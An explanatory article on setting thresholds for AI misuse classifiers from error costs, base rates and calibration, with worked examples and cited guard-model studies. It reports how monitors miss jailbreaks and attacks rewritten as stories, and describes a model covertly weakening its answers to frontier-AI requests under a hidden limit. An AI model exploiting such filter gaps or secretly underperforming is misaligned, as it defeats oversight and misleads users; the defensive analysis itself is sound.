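# Setting thresholds on AI misuse classifiers from the costs of errors, and what happens to the guarantees when prompts change

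## Scores, thresholds and the two errors of a misuse filter

A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt, an answer or a whole exchange with an AI system is to involve harmful use, such as breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers as a second defence. Training the main model to refuse harmful requests helps, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. A filter also needs a threshold, the score above which it blocks the exchange, escalates it to a closer check or switches to a weaker model.

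Someone has to choose the threshold. Lowering it stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as nurses' questions about overdoses and security engineers' questions about exploits.

### Three forms of classifier, and which of them give a usable score

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples to judge content. Meta released an early one, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The team built it from a seven-billion-parameter model and 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of which they kept back for evaluation. Llama Guard begins its answer with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that first token (a word or piece of a word) is the score. IBM's guard model, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), answers "Yes" or "No" instead. Its developers add up the probabilities of all the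 variants of each word among the most likely tokens, so that a stray capital letter does not distort the score.

Some guard models output labels instead of a score with an adjustable threshold. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard trained to answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The operator counts controversial cases as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. Neither mode is better on every benchmark. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real users' prompts, the largest version gets an F1 score (a combined measure, out of 100, of how well it picks out the harmful class) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, it does better in strict mode, scoring 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

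A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the content together with an instruction to judge it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether three Gemini models could detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each model returned a verdict without a score, so an operator who wanted fewer misses could adjust only the wording of the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. Eight other wordings brought no significant improvement.

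A prompted model can provide a score through the probabilities of its answer tokens or by stating its confidence. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on nine safety datasets with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at thresholds that flagged at most 1% of the benign texts. With the model's reasoning switched off, token probabilities caught 30.6% of the harmful texts on average and stated confidence caught 10.0%. On several datasets, stated confidence caught none. The two scores ranked the texts in much the same order. Stated confidence seems to do worse because a model states only a few distinct values, so many texts get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

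Token probabilities also become less useful for setting a threshold when the model reasons before its verdict. A guard that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 3 caught 40.0% of harmful texts at the 1% limit when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, even though reasoning improved its overall accuracy. The model becomes nearly certain as it reasons, even when it is wrong. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard for text and images were at zero or one, which leaves almost no range in which to set a threshold. Na's own guard, which gives its verdict in a single pass, produced smoothly spread scores.

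A probe is a small classifier whose input is the protected model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway while it processes a text. In the simplest version, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, averages these sums over the tokens and maps the result to a continuous score between 0 and 1. This takes very little computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

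Operators can also combine the forms. In the filter that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned guard. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard's, both on the log-odds scale. The last decision compares this combined score with a single threshold.

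A classifier's scores can rank prompts well without being calibrated probabilities. If they were calibrated, about one in five of the prompts scored 0.2 would be harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and another guard model, WildGuard, are among the strongest classifiers but have less reliable confidence estimates. A method for choosing a threshold that uses only the order of the scores can work with either guard without recalibration, but one that treats the scores as probabilities would be affected by their errors.

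### The two error rates and a running example

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the filter flags. The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of harmful prompts that it lets through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that watch for misbehaviour, defines the miss rate as FN / (TP + FN), where FN is the number of harmful cases the monitor missed and TP is the number it caught. Many papers instead report recall, also called the true positive rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

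Each rate is calculated from one class of prompts only, so neither rate changes if misuse becomes twice as common but the mix of prompts within each class stays the same. The base rate, written π, is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Both rates depend on the threshold and the traffic as well as on the classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an FPR of 0.3% on ordinary coding prompts in the tests by Kramár and colleagues, but 14.09% on benign cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks.

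As a running example, take a filter that receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, so that π = 0.0001. The scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0, the scores of harmful prompts follow one with mean 3, and both have standard deviation 1. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At a threshold t, the FPR is then 1 − Φ(t) and the miss rate is Φ(t − 3). Two thresholds give these results, with counts rounded to whole prompts:

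| Threshold | FPR | Benign prompts flagged | Miss rate | Harmful prompts missed | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.68% | 66,801 | 6.68% | 7 | 93 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 1,350 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The two error rates are equal at a threshold of 1.5 because it lies halfway between the two means. The error counts are very different because there are 9,999 benign prompts for every harmful one. With the threshold raised to 3, the filter flags about 65,450 fewer benign prompts and misses 43 more harmful ones, or roughly 1,500 fewer benign prompts flagged for each extra miss. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error, which the error rates don't measure.

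Plotting the true positive rate against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. A classifier that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and a better one bends towards the corner where it catches all misuse and flags nothing benign. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier to another point on the same curve, so getting a better curve takes a better classifier. A prompted model that returns only verdicts has a single point.

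Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the running example the AUROC is about 0.983, yet the classifier misses half of all misuse at a threshold of 3. The AUROC averages the catch rate over the whole range of FPRs, most of which no operator would tolerate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of jailbreak detectors, some of which have a high AUROC but a low catch rate for a particular family of attacks. It recommends reporting the catch rate at a stated low FPR and keeping AUROC as a complementary measure of ranking.

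The two equal normal curves make the arithmetic easy to check, but real scores are less tidy. For instance, Chegini and colleagues found heavier tails on both the safe and the unsafe side when a model reasoned first, and heavy tails put more benign prompts at very high scores.

### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Suppose a filter is 99% accurate on both benign and harmful prompts, so its FPR and miss rate are both 1%. In the running example, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful prompts and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged prompts are harmful, so about 99% of the flags are wrong even though the filter classifies 99% of all prompts correctly.

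The share of flagged prompts that really are harmful is the filter's precision. It follows from the two error rates and the base rate:

precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the FPR is about as small as π. A filter that catches 99% of misuse at this base rate would need an FPR of about 0.01%, or one benign prompt in ten thousand, for half its flags to be right. In the running example, precision is 0.14% at a threshold of 1.5 and 3.6% at a threshold of 3.

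Overall accuracy, the share of all prompts that the filter classifies correctly, is nearly useless here because a filter that never flags anything scores 99.99%.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. In computer security, Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits a system for detecting break-ins, contrary to what people in the field had thought. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives an example for language models with a higher base rate than the running example. If 8% of queries are malicious and a detector classifies 90% of each class correctly, then out of 100 queries it flags about 7 of the 8 malicious ones and about 9 of the 92 benign ones, for a precision of 44%. At the running example's base rate, about one in 1,100 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

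The 8% and 0.01% figures differ largely because they count different things as harmful. The 8% figure comes from collections of chatbot conversations and covers many kinds of malicious queries. A filter for weapons of mass destruction targets much rarer queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse on a month of live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. That is a share of all traffic, not just benign queries, so it is not an FPR. But it sets an upper limit on precision for any assumed base rate. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful and the filter flags 500, at most one in five flags can be correct.

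Low precision is tolerable when a flag from a lightweight probe only sends the exchange to a second classifier, because a false positive then uses only some extra computing time. If the flag instead ends the conversation, a false positive cuts off a user whose request was harmless.

### Choosing a threshold on one set of prompts and using it on another

Nobody knows a filter's true error rates on live traffic, so developers estimate them from labelled examples. They need three separate sets: a training set to fit the classifier, a calibration set (which many papers call the validation set) to choose the threshold, and a test set to measure the resulting error rates. The test set should not be used to fit the classifier or choose the threshold.

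Training the classifier, choosing its threshold and testing the result should use separate data, because each choice partly fits chance patterns in the data used to make it. A classifier usually separates misuse from legitimate prompts better on its training examples than on new ones, so a threshold chosen on those examples would be based on overly optimistic scores. For the same reason, a threshold picked because it did best on the calibration set will tend to perform better there than on new data.

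Researchers sometimes use one set for two purposes. Kramár and colleagues let no prompt appear in more than one of their three sets, but they used the validation set both to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe and to set that probe's threshold. In experiments on mixing pairs of classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the mixing weight on the test set. This makes the mixtures look somewhat better than they are, though probably not by much for the pairing of probe and guard, since equal weights did nearly as well.

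Even a clean split supports a conclusion about new prompts only if they resemble the calibration set in the right way. The usual condition is that the new prompts and the calibration set are exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of the data does not depend on their order. For example, if someone draws ten apples one after another from a thoroughly mixed crate, the tenth is as likely as any other to be the heaviest, so it has a one in ten chance of outweighing the first nine (ignoring ties). This requires no knowledge of how apple weights vary. The draws need not be independent either, since each apple removed slightly changes what is left in the crate. But if the grocer packed the small apples on top, or if the tenth apple comes from another orchard, the one in ten figure is no longer justified.

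The mix of prompts a filter sees keeps changing. For example, a company may open its chatbot to schoolchildren, or a new coding tool may start sending the chatbot prompts hundreds of pages long. Changes caused by attackers are harder to handle, because attackers can see which of their prompts the filter blocks and adjust the next ones.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to choose the threshold and the data the filter is later applied to. The base rate, the benign prompts, the harmful prompts or several of these can change while the classifier and the threshold stay the same. An operator who sets a threshold is therefore relying on a claim about prompts that nobody has written yet, and the question is how far guarantees based on the old data hold for those prompts.

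## The threshold that a cost ratio implies

An operator who knows how likely a prompt is to be harmful and what each kind of error costs can decide whether to flag the prompt or let it through by choosing the action with the lower expected cost. The resulting threshold depends only on the cost ratio r, the cost of one missed misuse divided by the cost of one wrongly flagged benign prompt.

### From four costs to one ratio

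A filter can flag a prompt or let it through, and the prompt can be harmful or benign, so there are four costs to consider. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the best decision from all four, including the costs of correct decisions. In Elkan's notation, c₁₀ is the cost of flagging a benign prompt. The first digit is the action (1 for flagging) and the second is the true class (1 for harmful). Elkan puts the actions in rows, but the table below puts the true classes in rows so that the costs to compare are in the same row. *THORS* (Tian and Zhang, 2018), a method for finding thresholds from ranked scores without probabilities, also uses this layout. The numbers in the table are invented.

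| True class | Let through | Flag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | c₀₀ = −1 | c₁₀ = 1 | C_FP = c₁₀ − c₀₀ = 2 |
| Harmful | c₀₁ = 2,001 | c₁₁ = 1 | C_FN = c₀₁ − c₁₁ = 2,000 |

In this example, answering a benign prompt is worth one unit, which counts as a cost of −1. Every flag takes one unit of a reviewer's time, and misuse that gets through does 2,001 units of damage.

Let p be the probability that a particular prompt is harmful. The two expected costs are:

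letting it through: (1 − p)c₀₀ + p·c₀₁

flagging it: (1 − p)c₁₀ + p·c₁₁

The filter should flag the prompt when letting it through costs more. Moving the terms with p to one side and those with 1 − p to the other gives

p(c₀₁ − c₁₁) > (1 − p)(c₁₀ − c₀₀), or p·C_FN > (1 − p)C_FP.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 1/(1 + r).

The threshold depends on the four costs only through r, the ratio of the two differences. Adding the same amount to both cells of a row doesn't change the threshold, because the filter's action cannot change which row the prompt is in and the operator incurs that amount either way. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive number doesn't change it either. In the example, r is 2,000/2 = 1,000, so the filter should flag any prompt with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harmful.

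This is why a faulty cost matrix can still produce the right threshold. Elkan criticises the matrix that came with a dataset of German loan applications. It assigns the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant is, so the two entries for refusal should be equal, and a repaid loan should count as a gain of 1. The faulty matrix gives the wrong totals, but it leads to the same loans as the corrected one because the difference between lending and refusing is still 1 for applicants who would repay and 5 for those who would default. A filter's operator would get the wrong threshold by counting the value of an answer twice, as a gain when the filter lets a benign prompt through and as a loss when it flags one, because this increases the difference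 between the two decisions.

Both differences must be positive, which Elkan calls the reasonableness conditions. If flagging a benign prompt cost no more than answering it, and answering a harmful prompt cost more than flagging it, flagging every prompt would minimize the expected cost.

Under this rule, the operator should often act as if the less probable class were the true one. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, while approving it loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. For a $1,000 payment, wrongly refusing leaves the bank $40 worse off than approving, and wrongly approving leaves it $1,020 worse off than refusing, so the bank should refuse once the chance of fraud exceeds 3.8%. A threshold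 of 0.5, the default in much software, is right only when r = 1, that is, when a missed misuse and a wrongly blocked request have equal costs.

Developers can also build the cost ratio into training. Elkan proved that they can make a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 follow the rule by giving each benign training example a weight of 1/r. But Elkan argued that reweighting had little effect on the learning methods of the time, and recommended training on unmodified data and then applying the threshold implied by the cost ratio to the classifier's probabilities.

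### The same rule for raw scores

Many classifiers produce a score that nobody has converted to a probability. For these, write f₁(s) for how common a score s is among harmful prompts (its probability density) and f₀(s) for how common it is among benign ones. Their ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s) is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule links it to the probability p through the odds, p/(1 − p):

p/(1 − p) = [π/(1 − π)] × [f₁(s)/f₀(s)]

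The condition p > 1/(1 + r) is the same as p/(1 − p) > 1/r. Substituting this gives the rule for raw scores: flag when

f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (1 − π)/(πr).

If the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, this is a single threshold on the score. That holds for the two normal curves of the running example. Their likelihood ratio is e^(3s − 4.5), and taking logarithms gives a threshold of

t = 1.5 + ⅓ ln[(1 − π)/(πr)].

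The table shows the result for three cost ratios. Total cost is per million prompts, with one false positive as the unit.

| r | Threshold on p | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold on the score | FPR | Miss rate | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51.4% | 1,200 | 51 | 6,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 2.27 | 1.17% | 23.2% | 11,700 | 23 | 34,900 |
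| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1.50 | 6.68% | 6.68% | 66,800 | 7 | 133,600 |

At r = 1,000, the thresholds of 1.5 and 3 from the earlier table would cost about 73,500 and 51,300 units, and flagging nothing would cost 100,000. The best threshold still lets through nearly a quarter of the misuse. Lowering it would catch more, but each extra catch would bring more than 1,000 extra false positives, which is more than the operator has said a catch is worth. The average over all flags is lower, at about 152 false positives per catch, because misuse makes up a larger share of the prompts that score well above the threshold.

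### Where the base rate enters

At r = 1,000 the threshold on p is 0.1% whether misuse is common or rare, because the probability rule does not include π. The operator still has to account for the base rate, because p is the probability that a prompt from this particular traffic is harmful, which depends on π. If misuse doubles and nothing else changes, the odds that each prompt is harmful double, and more prompts cross the 0.1% threshold.

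The likelihood-ratio rule includes the base rate π explicitly. When misuse is rare, the required ratio is very close to 1/(πr), so getting the base rate wrong by a factor of ten makes the threshold as bad as getting the cost ratio wrong by a factor of ten. In the running example, doubling π lowers the best threshold for r = 1,000 from 2.27 to 2.04.

The probability that a classifier reports can depend on an assumed base rate. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model introduced in *Safety Reconstructed*, estimates how well a text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and its score is the logarithm of the ratio. Its developers convert the score to a probability by assuming that the two classes are equally common, and they trained the model on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. An output of 0.5 therefore means that the text fits both labels equally well. On traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful,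 a prompt with that output has a 0.01% probability of being harmful.

If the classifier in the running example reported probabilities for traffic split evenly between misuse and benign prompts, and the operator applied the 0.1% threshold to them, the filter would block 79% of benign prompts. It would flag every prompt with a likelihood ratio above 0.001, which corresponds to a score threshold of −0.80. The right threshold on those probabilities is 91%.

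Elkan proved a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. It divides the odds by the old value of π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate, and multiplies by the new one. The formula is exact as long as the mix of prompts within each class stays the same.

### What overconfidence does to the threshold

The probability rule also needs the score to be a calibrated probability. Overconfident classifiers give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

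Suppose a guard doubles the log-odds of every prompt, which squares the odds. At r = 1,000, the filter should flag a prompt with a true 1% chance of being harmful, because 1% is ten times the threshold. The prompt's true odds are 1 to 99, but the guard outputs odds of 1 to 9,801, a probability of about 0.01%, so the filter lets the prompt through.

A prompt now needs true odds of about 1 to 32 before the guard outputs 1 to 1,000, so the operator who chose a cost ratio of 1,000 is in effect using 32. In the running example, this moves the score threshold from 2.27 to 3.42, raises missed harmful prompts from 23 to 66 and nearly doubles the total cost, to about 66,500. Whenever r is above 1, the threshold is below one half, where this kind of overconfidence lowers the guard's probabilities and causes extra misses.

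Detectors give very low probabilities to real attacks. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text that inserts an attacker's instructions into a model's input. At a threshold of 50%, the 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks and gave the missed ones an average probability of 1.07%. The study's illustrative costs, 1 for a false positive and 100 for a miss, imply a threshold of 0.99%. A few high values can raise an average, so many of the missed attacks were probably below even that threshold.

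### Turning scores into calibrated probabilities

Developers can correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining it by fitting a function from scores to probabilities on the calibration set.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), choosing the slope a and the intercept b that make the observed labels most likely. This curve is exactly right for the running example, with a = 3 and b = −13.71. If the calibration set were half harmful, the fit would give the same slope but an intercept of −4.5. The difference of 9.21 comes from the change in base rate, and the developer has to subtract it from the intercept before using the probabilities on live traffic.

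Temperature scaling is a simpler version that divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 would exactly fix the overconfident guard above. The method has no intercept, so it cannot correct for a wrong base rate.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The procedure sorts the calibration prompts by score, assigns 0 to each benign prompt and 1 to each harmful one, and averages neighbouring values wherever they are out of order. Five prompts labelled, in order of score, benign, benign, harmful, benign and harmful would get the probabilities 0, 0, ½, ½ and 1.

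This flexibility takes a lot of data, especially at thresholds as low as 0.1%. Among prompts with that probability of being harmful, a developer has to label about 1,000 to find one harmful case. Estimating the rate to within about 20% takes roughly 25 harmful cases, or 25,000 labelled prompts with scores near the threshold. A calibration set with extra harmful prompts needs fewer labels, but the developer must then know the base rate of harmful prompts in live traffic to convert the result into a live probability.

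None of these methods makes the classifier better at telling harmful prompts from benign ones. Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling keep the order of the scores, and isotonic regression only adds ties. Better probabilities therefore only help the operator find the right point on the ROC curve.

### How far off guard models' probabilities are

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they group predictions into bins by stated confidence and measure the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

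*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 percentage points. WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8, but its calibration error on them was 34.9 points. Temperature scaling, fitted on one benchmark and applied to the rest, reduced WildGuard's average calibration error on prompts only from 14.4 to 14.0 points.

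*Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 models and found average errors from 8.8 points for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8 for a small Granite Guardian. Newer guards were not clearly better, since Llama Guard 4 had an average error of 12.7 points and Llama Guard 3 had 9.5. The same model's error can also vary widely between benchmarks. The largest Qwen3Guard was off by 3.2 points on one and 26.9 on another.

Measurements of the same guard can differ too. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, *Safety Reconstructed* put the error of the smallest Qwen3Guard at 28.8 points, while *UniGuard* (2026) put it at 4.5. Part of the gap may come from the definition of harm, because a probability of harm can be calibrated for only one definition. *Safety Reconstructed* used the strict mode, which counts controversial prompts as unsafe.

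The errors grow on unfamiliar formats. In the *UniGuard* tests, the same small Qwen3Guard had errors of 4 to 8 points on four prompt benchmarks, but 39 to 49 points on records of AI agents' actions and on judgements under policies supplied with the input. It also classified most of this material badly, so recalibration alone would not have been enough. *UniGuard* also presents a guard trained on more formats. Without any correction for confidence, that guard's average error on the new material was about 30 points. Temperature scaling reduced this to 18.5, and a training penalty that was larger for overconfidence than for underconfidence reduced it to 7.9.

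Lan and colleagues also found that temperature scaling helped only partly. It cut the calibration error of the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 82 to 57 points and raised the average probability of the missed attacks from 1.07% to 28.7%. The ranking stayed as poor as before, and the detector caught 1.2% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Jev, a commercial model trained to produce calibrated probabilities for decisions, had a calibration error of 54 points. Attacks made up 88% of the test examples, so these figures do not carry over to ordinary traffic.

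Some guards are much better calibrated on familiar material. Na reports a calibration error of 4.3 points for a single-pass guard, and 1.5 after temperature scaling. Even 1.5 points is 15 times a threshold of 0.1%, and ECE is a poor measure of errors in that range. With ten equal bins, a guard could assign a probability of 0.01% to prompts that are harmful 1% of the time, and this would add less than one point to its ECE. An operator with a high cost ratio therefore needs to check calibration near the threshold.

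Ranking seems to hold up better than calibration when the data change. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guardrail's decision was correct, and tested them on datasets left out of training, rotating through 13 in all. They combined five such models with three guardrails. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.78, so a correct decision usually scored higher than an incorrect one, but its raw probabilities were off by 20.6 points on average. The weakest combination had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing. These models predict errors rather than harm, so they give only indirect evidence about misuse scores. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production, and recommend choosing thresholds from rankings tested on real data.

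Elkan gave similar advice in 2001 about naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank examples correctly but usually give probabilities that are too extreme. He recommended finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. Some recent monitors don't use probabilities at all. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a cyberattack monitor with thresholds set directly on a probe's raw output or on a language model's harmfulness score from 0 to 100.

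## Putting a number on the cost ratio

The operator has to supply the cost ratio r whether the threshold comes from probabilities or from rankings, and this requires estimating both costs.

### What a miss and a false positive cost

The cost of a miss is the extra harm that the answer makes possible, so the operator has to subtract the harm the attacker could have done anyway. Anthropic reasoned this way in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. The company was worried about "uplift", meaning help that an attacker could use to cause serious harm and could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine.

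Uplift shrinks as other tools improve. In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same finding today would give an attacker no uplift, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Most misses also lead to no harm. The main model may refuse anyway, its answer may be wrong, or the attacker may fail at a later step. The average cost of a miss is roughly the amount it raises the chance of an attack, multiplied by the damage the attack would do. With invented numbers, if one missed request in ten million leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened, and the attack does $10 billion of damage, the average miss costs $1,000. If a wrongly blocked request costs a user $1 of time, r is 1,000. If the chance were one in a million instead, r would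 be 10,000, but such attacks are too rare for anyone to measure which chance is right.

A miss can harm the operator even if it gives an attacker no uplift. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government placed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until July 1. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. The misses therefore gave attackers almost no uplift, but they were followed by nearly three weeks without the company's best model. Anthropic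 then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false positives in routine coding and debugging. An operator therefore has to decide whether r measures costs to the public, to the company or to both.

The harm from a false positive goes beyond one lost answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the effects on users of the current versions. A blocked request usually goes to a weaker Opus model, which then stays selected for the rest of the conversation. If the user switches back, the original request may trigger the filter again because it is still in the conversation. A web page or file that the user did not write can also trigger it. Users can report mistakes, and security professionals can apply for looser limits, but both take time. In biology, a false positive can also cost the user money,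 because Anthropic charges even for requests it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filter.

Lost trust is harder to quantify. Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit that deliberately weakened its answers to requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers protested within hours, and that the company made the limit visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff". Multiplying the affected traffic by the value of a lost answer would have badly underestimated the harm. People whose requests were never filtered were also angry, because a hidden filter gives every user a reason to doubt the answers.

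### How the filter's action changes the ratio

The cost of each error depends on what the filter does with a flagged prompt. Suppose an answer from the strong model is worth 1 unit to a benign user and does 1,000 units of damage, on average, in a harmful exchange. A weaker model's answer is worth 0.8 units and does 100 units of damage. These figures are invented, and the refusal in the table is assumed to do no harm beyond the lost answer.

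| Action on a flag | C_FP | C_FN | r | Threshold on p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| Fallback to the weaker model | 0.2 | 900 | 4,500 | 0.022% |

Falling back makes a false positive a fifth as harmful and reduces the benefit of catching misuse by only a tenth, so the filter should flag far more prompts. In the running example, the best threshold falls from 2.27 to 1.77. The filter then flags about 38,700 benign prompts instead of 11,700, and misses 11 harmful ones instead of 23.

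This works only if the weaker model is much less useful to attackers. If it were just as useful, C_FN would be zero and flagging would achieve nothing. This was roughly true for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Fable 5 sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which could also find those vulnerabilities.

Benchmark scores give some idea of how much work a fallback to another model loses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, with its full safeguards and 60.9% with looser ones. In the run with full safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards blocked. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, blocked tasks scored zero, as they would after a refusal.

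Escalation to a second classifier gives the filter a third option. Count a wrongly blocked prompt as 1 unit and a miss as r units. Let e be the cost of running the second classifier, m its miss rate and f its FPR. The expected costs for a prompt with probability p of being harmful are:

letting it through: p·r

blocking it: 1 − p

escalating it: e + p·m·r + (1 − p)·f

With r = 1,000, e = 0.01, m = 10% and f = 1%, escalation has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 0.002% and 1%. Below that range the filter should let the prompt through, and above it the filter should block without a second check. The lower limit is about 45 times lower than the single threshold of 0.1%, because a false positive at the first stage usually leads only to a second check, not a block. The calculation assumes that the second classifier is equally accurate on every escalated prompt, which is optimistic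 if the two classifiers tend to make errors on the same prompts.

Kramár and colleagues built a filter of this kind at Google DeepMind. It uses the probe's score alone when that score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the remaining prompts. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the computing cost. Claude Opus 5 also has a probe that passes suspected cyberattack requests to a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

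### The weights behind Google DeepMind's cyber probes

Kramár and colleagues did not estimate r. In their January 2026 paper they gave each error rate a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average on the validation set. The weights were 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate and 2 for the FPR on "hard negatives", benign security questions that resemble attacks. The validation set contained no hard negatives, so the threshold minimized

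50·FPR + 5·FNR.

It might look as if this team considered a false positive ten times as costly as a miss. But these are weights on rates, and the two rates apply to very different numbers of prompts. The expected cost per prompt is

(1 − π)·C_FP·FPR + π·C_FN·FNR.

The two expressions have the same best threshold when their coefficients are in the same proportion, so that π·C_FN / [(1 − π)·C_FP] = 5/50. Solving for the cost ratio gives

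r = (5/50) × (1 − π)/π.

The paper gives no base rate. At the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000, r is about 1,000, so a miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a false positive. The same weights would imply an r of about 10 if one prompt in 100 were an attack, and about 10,000 if one in 100,000 were. An operator who keeps the weights fixed while misuse becomes more common is therefore treating each miss as less serious relative to a false positive, perhaps without noticing.

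The low weight on hard negatives needs the same conversion. Kramár and colleagues consider it acceptable to flag them occasionally, and give their FPR 1/25 of the weight of the FPR on ordinary traffic. But if security questions make up 1% of benign prompts, these weights make wrongly flagging a security question about four times as costly as wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt. Flagging the security question is less costly only if security questions make up more than about 4% of benign prompts.

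In an earlier version of the work, the team gave misses a weight of 1, which implies an r of about 200 at the same assumed base rate. They raised the weight to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. They also tried a fixed cap on the FPR but found its sudden jumps confusing. The paper gives results for both weightings, and the table shows them for the probe that the team selected for further tests. This probe averages scores over short stretches of text, using learned weights, and takes the highest average.

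| | Weight 5 on misses | Weight 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Implied r if π = 0.0001 | about 1,000 | about 200 |
| FPR, ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| FPR, benign security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Miss rate, short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Miss rate, published jailbreaks | 2.41% | 7.67% |
| Miss rate, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

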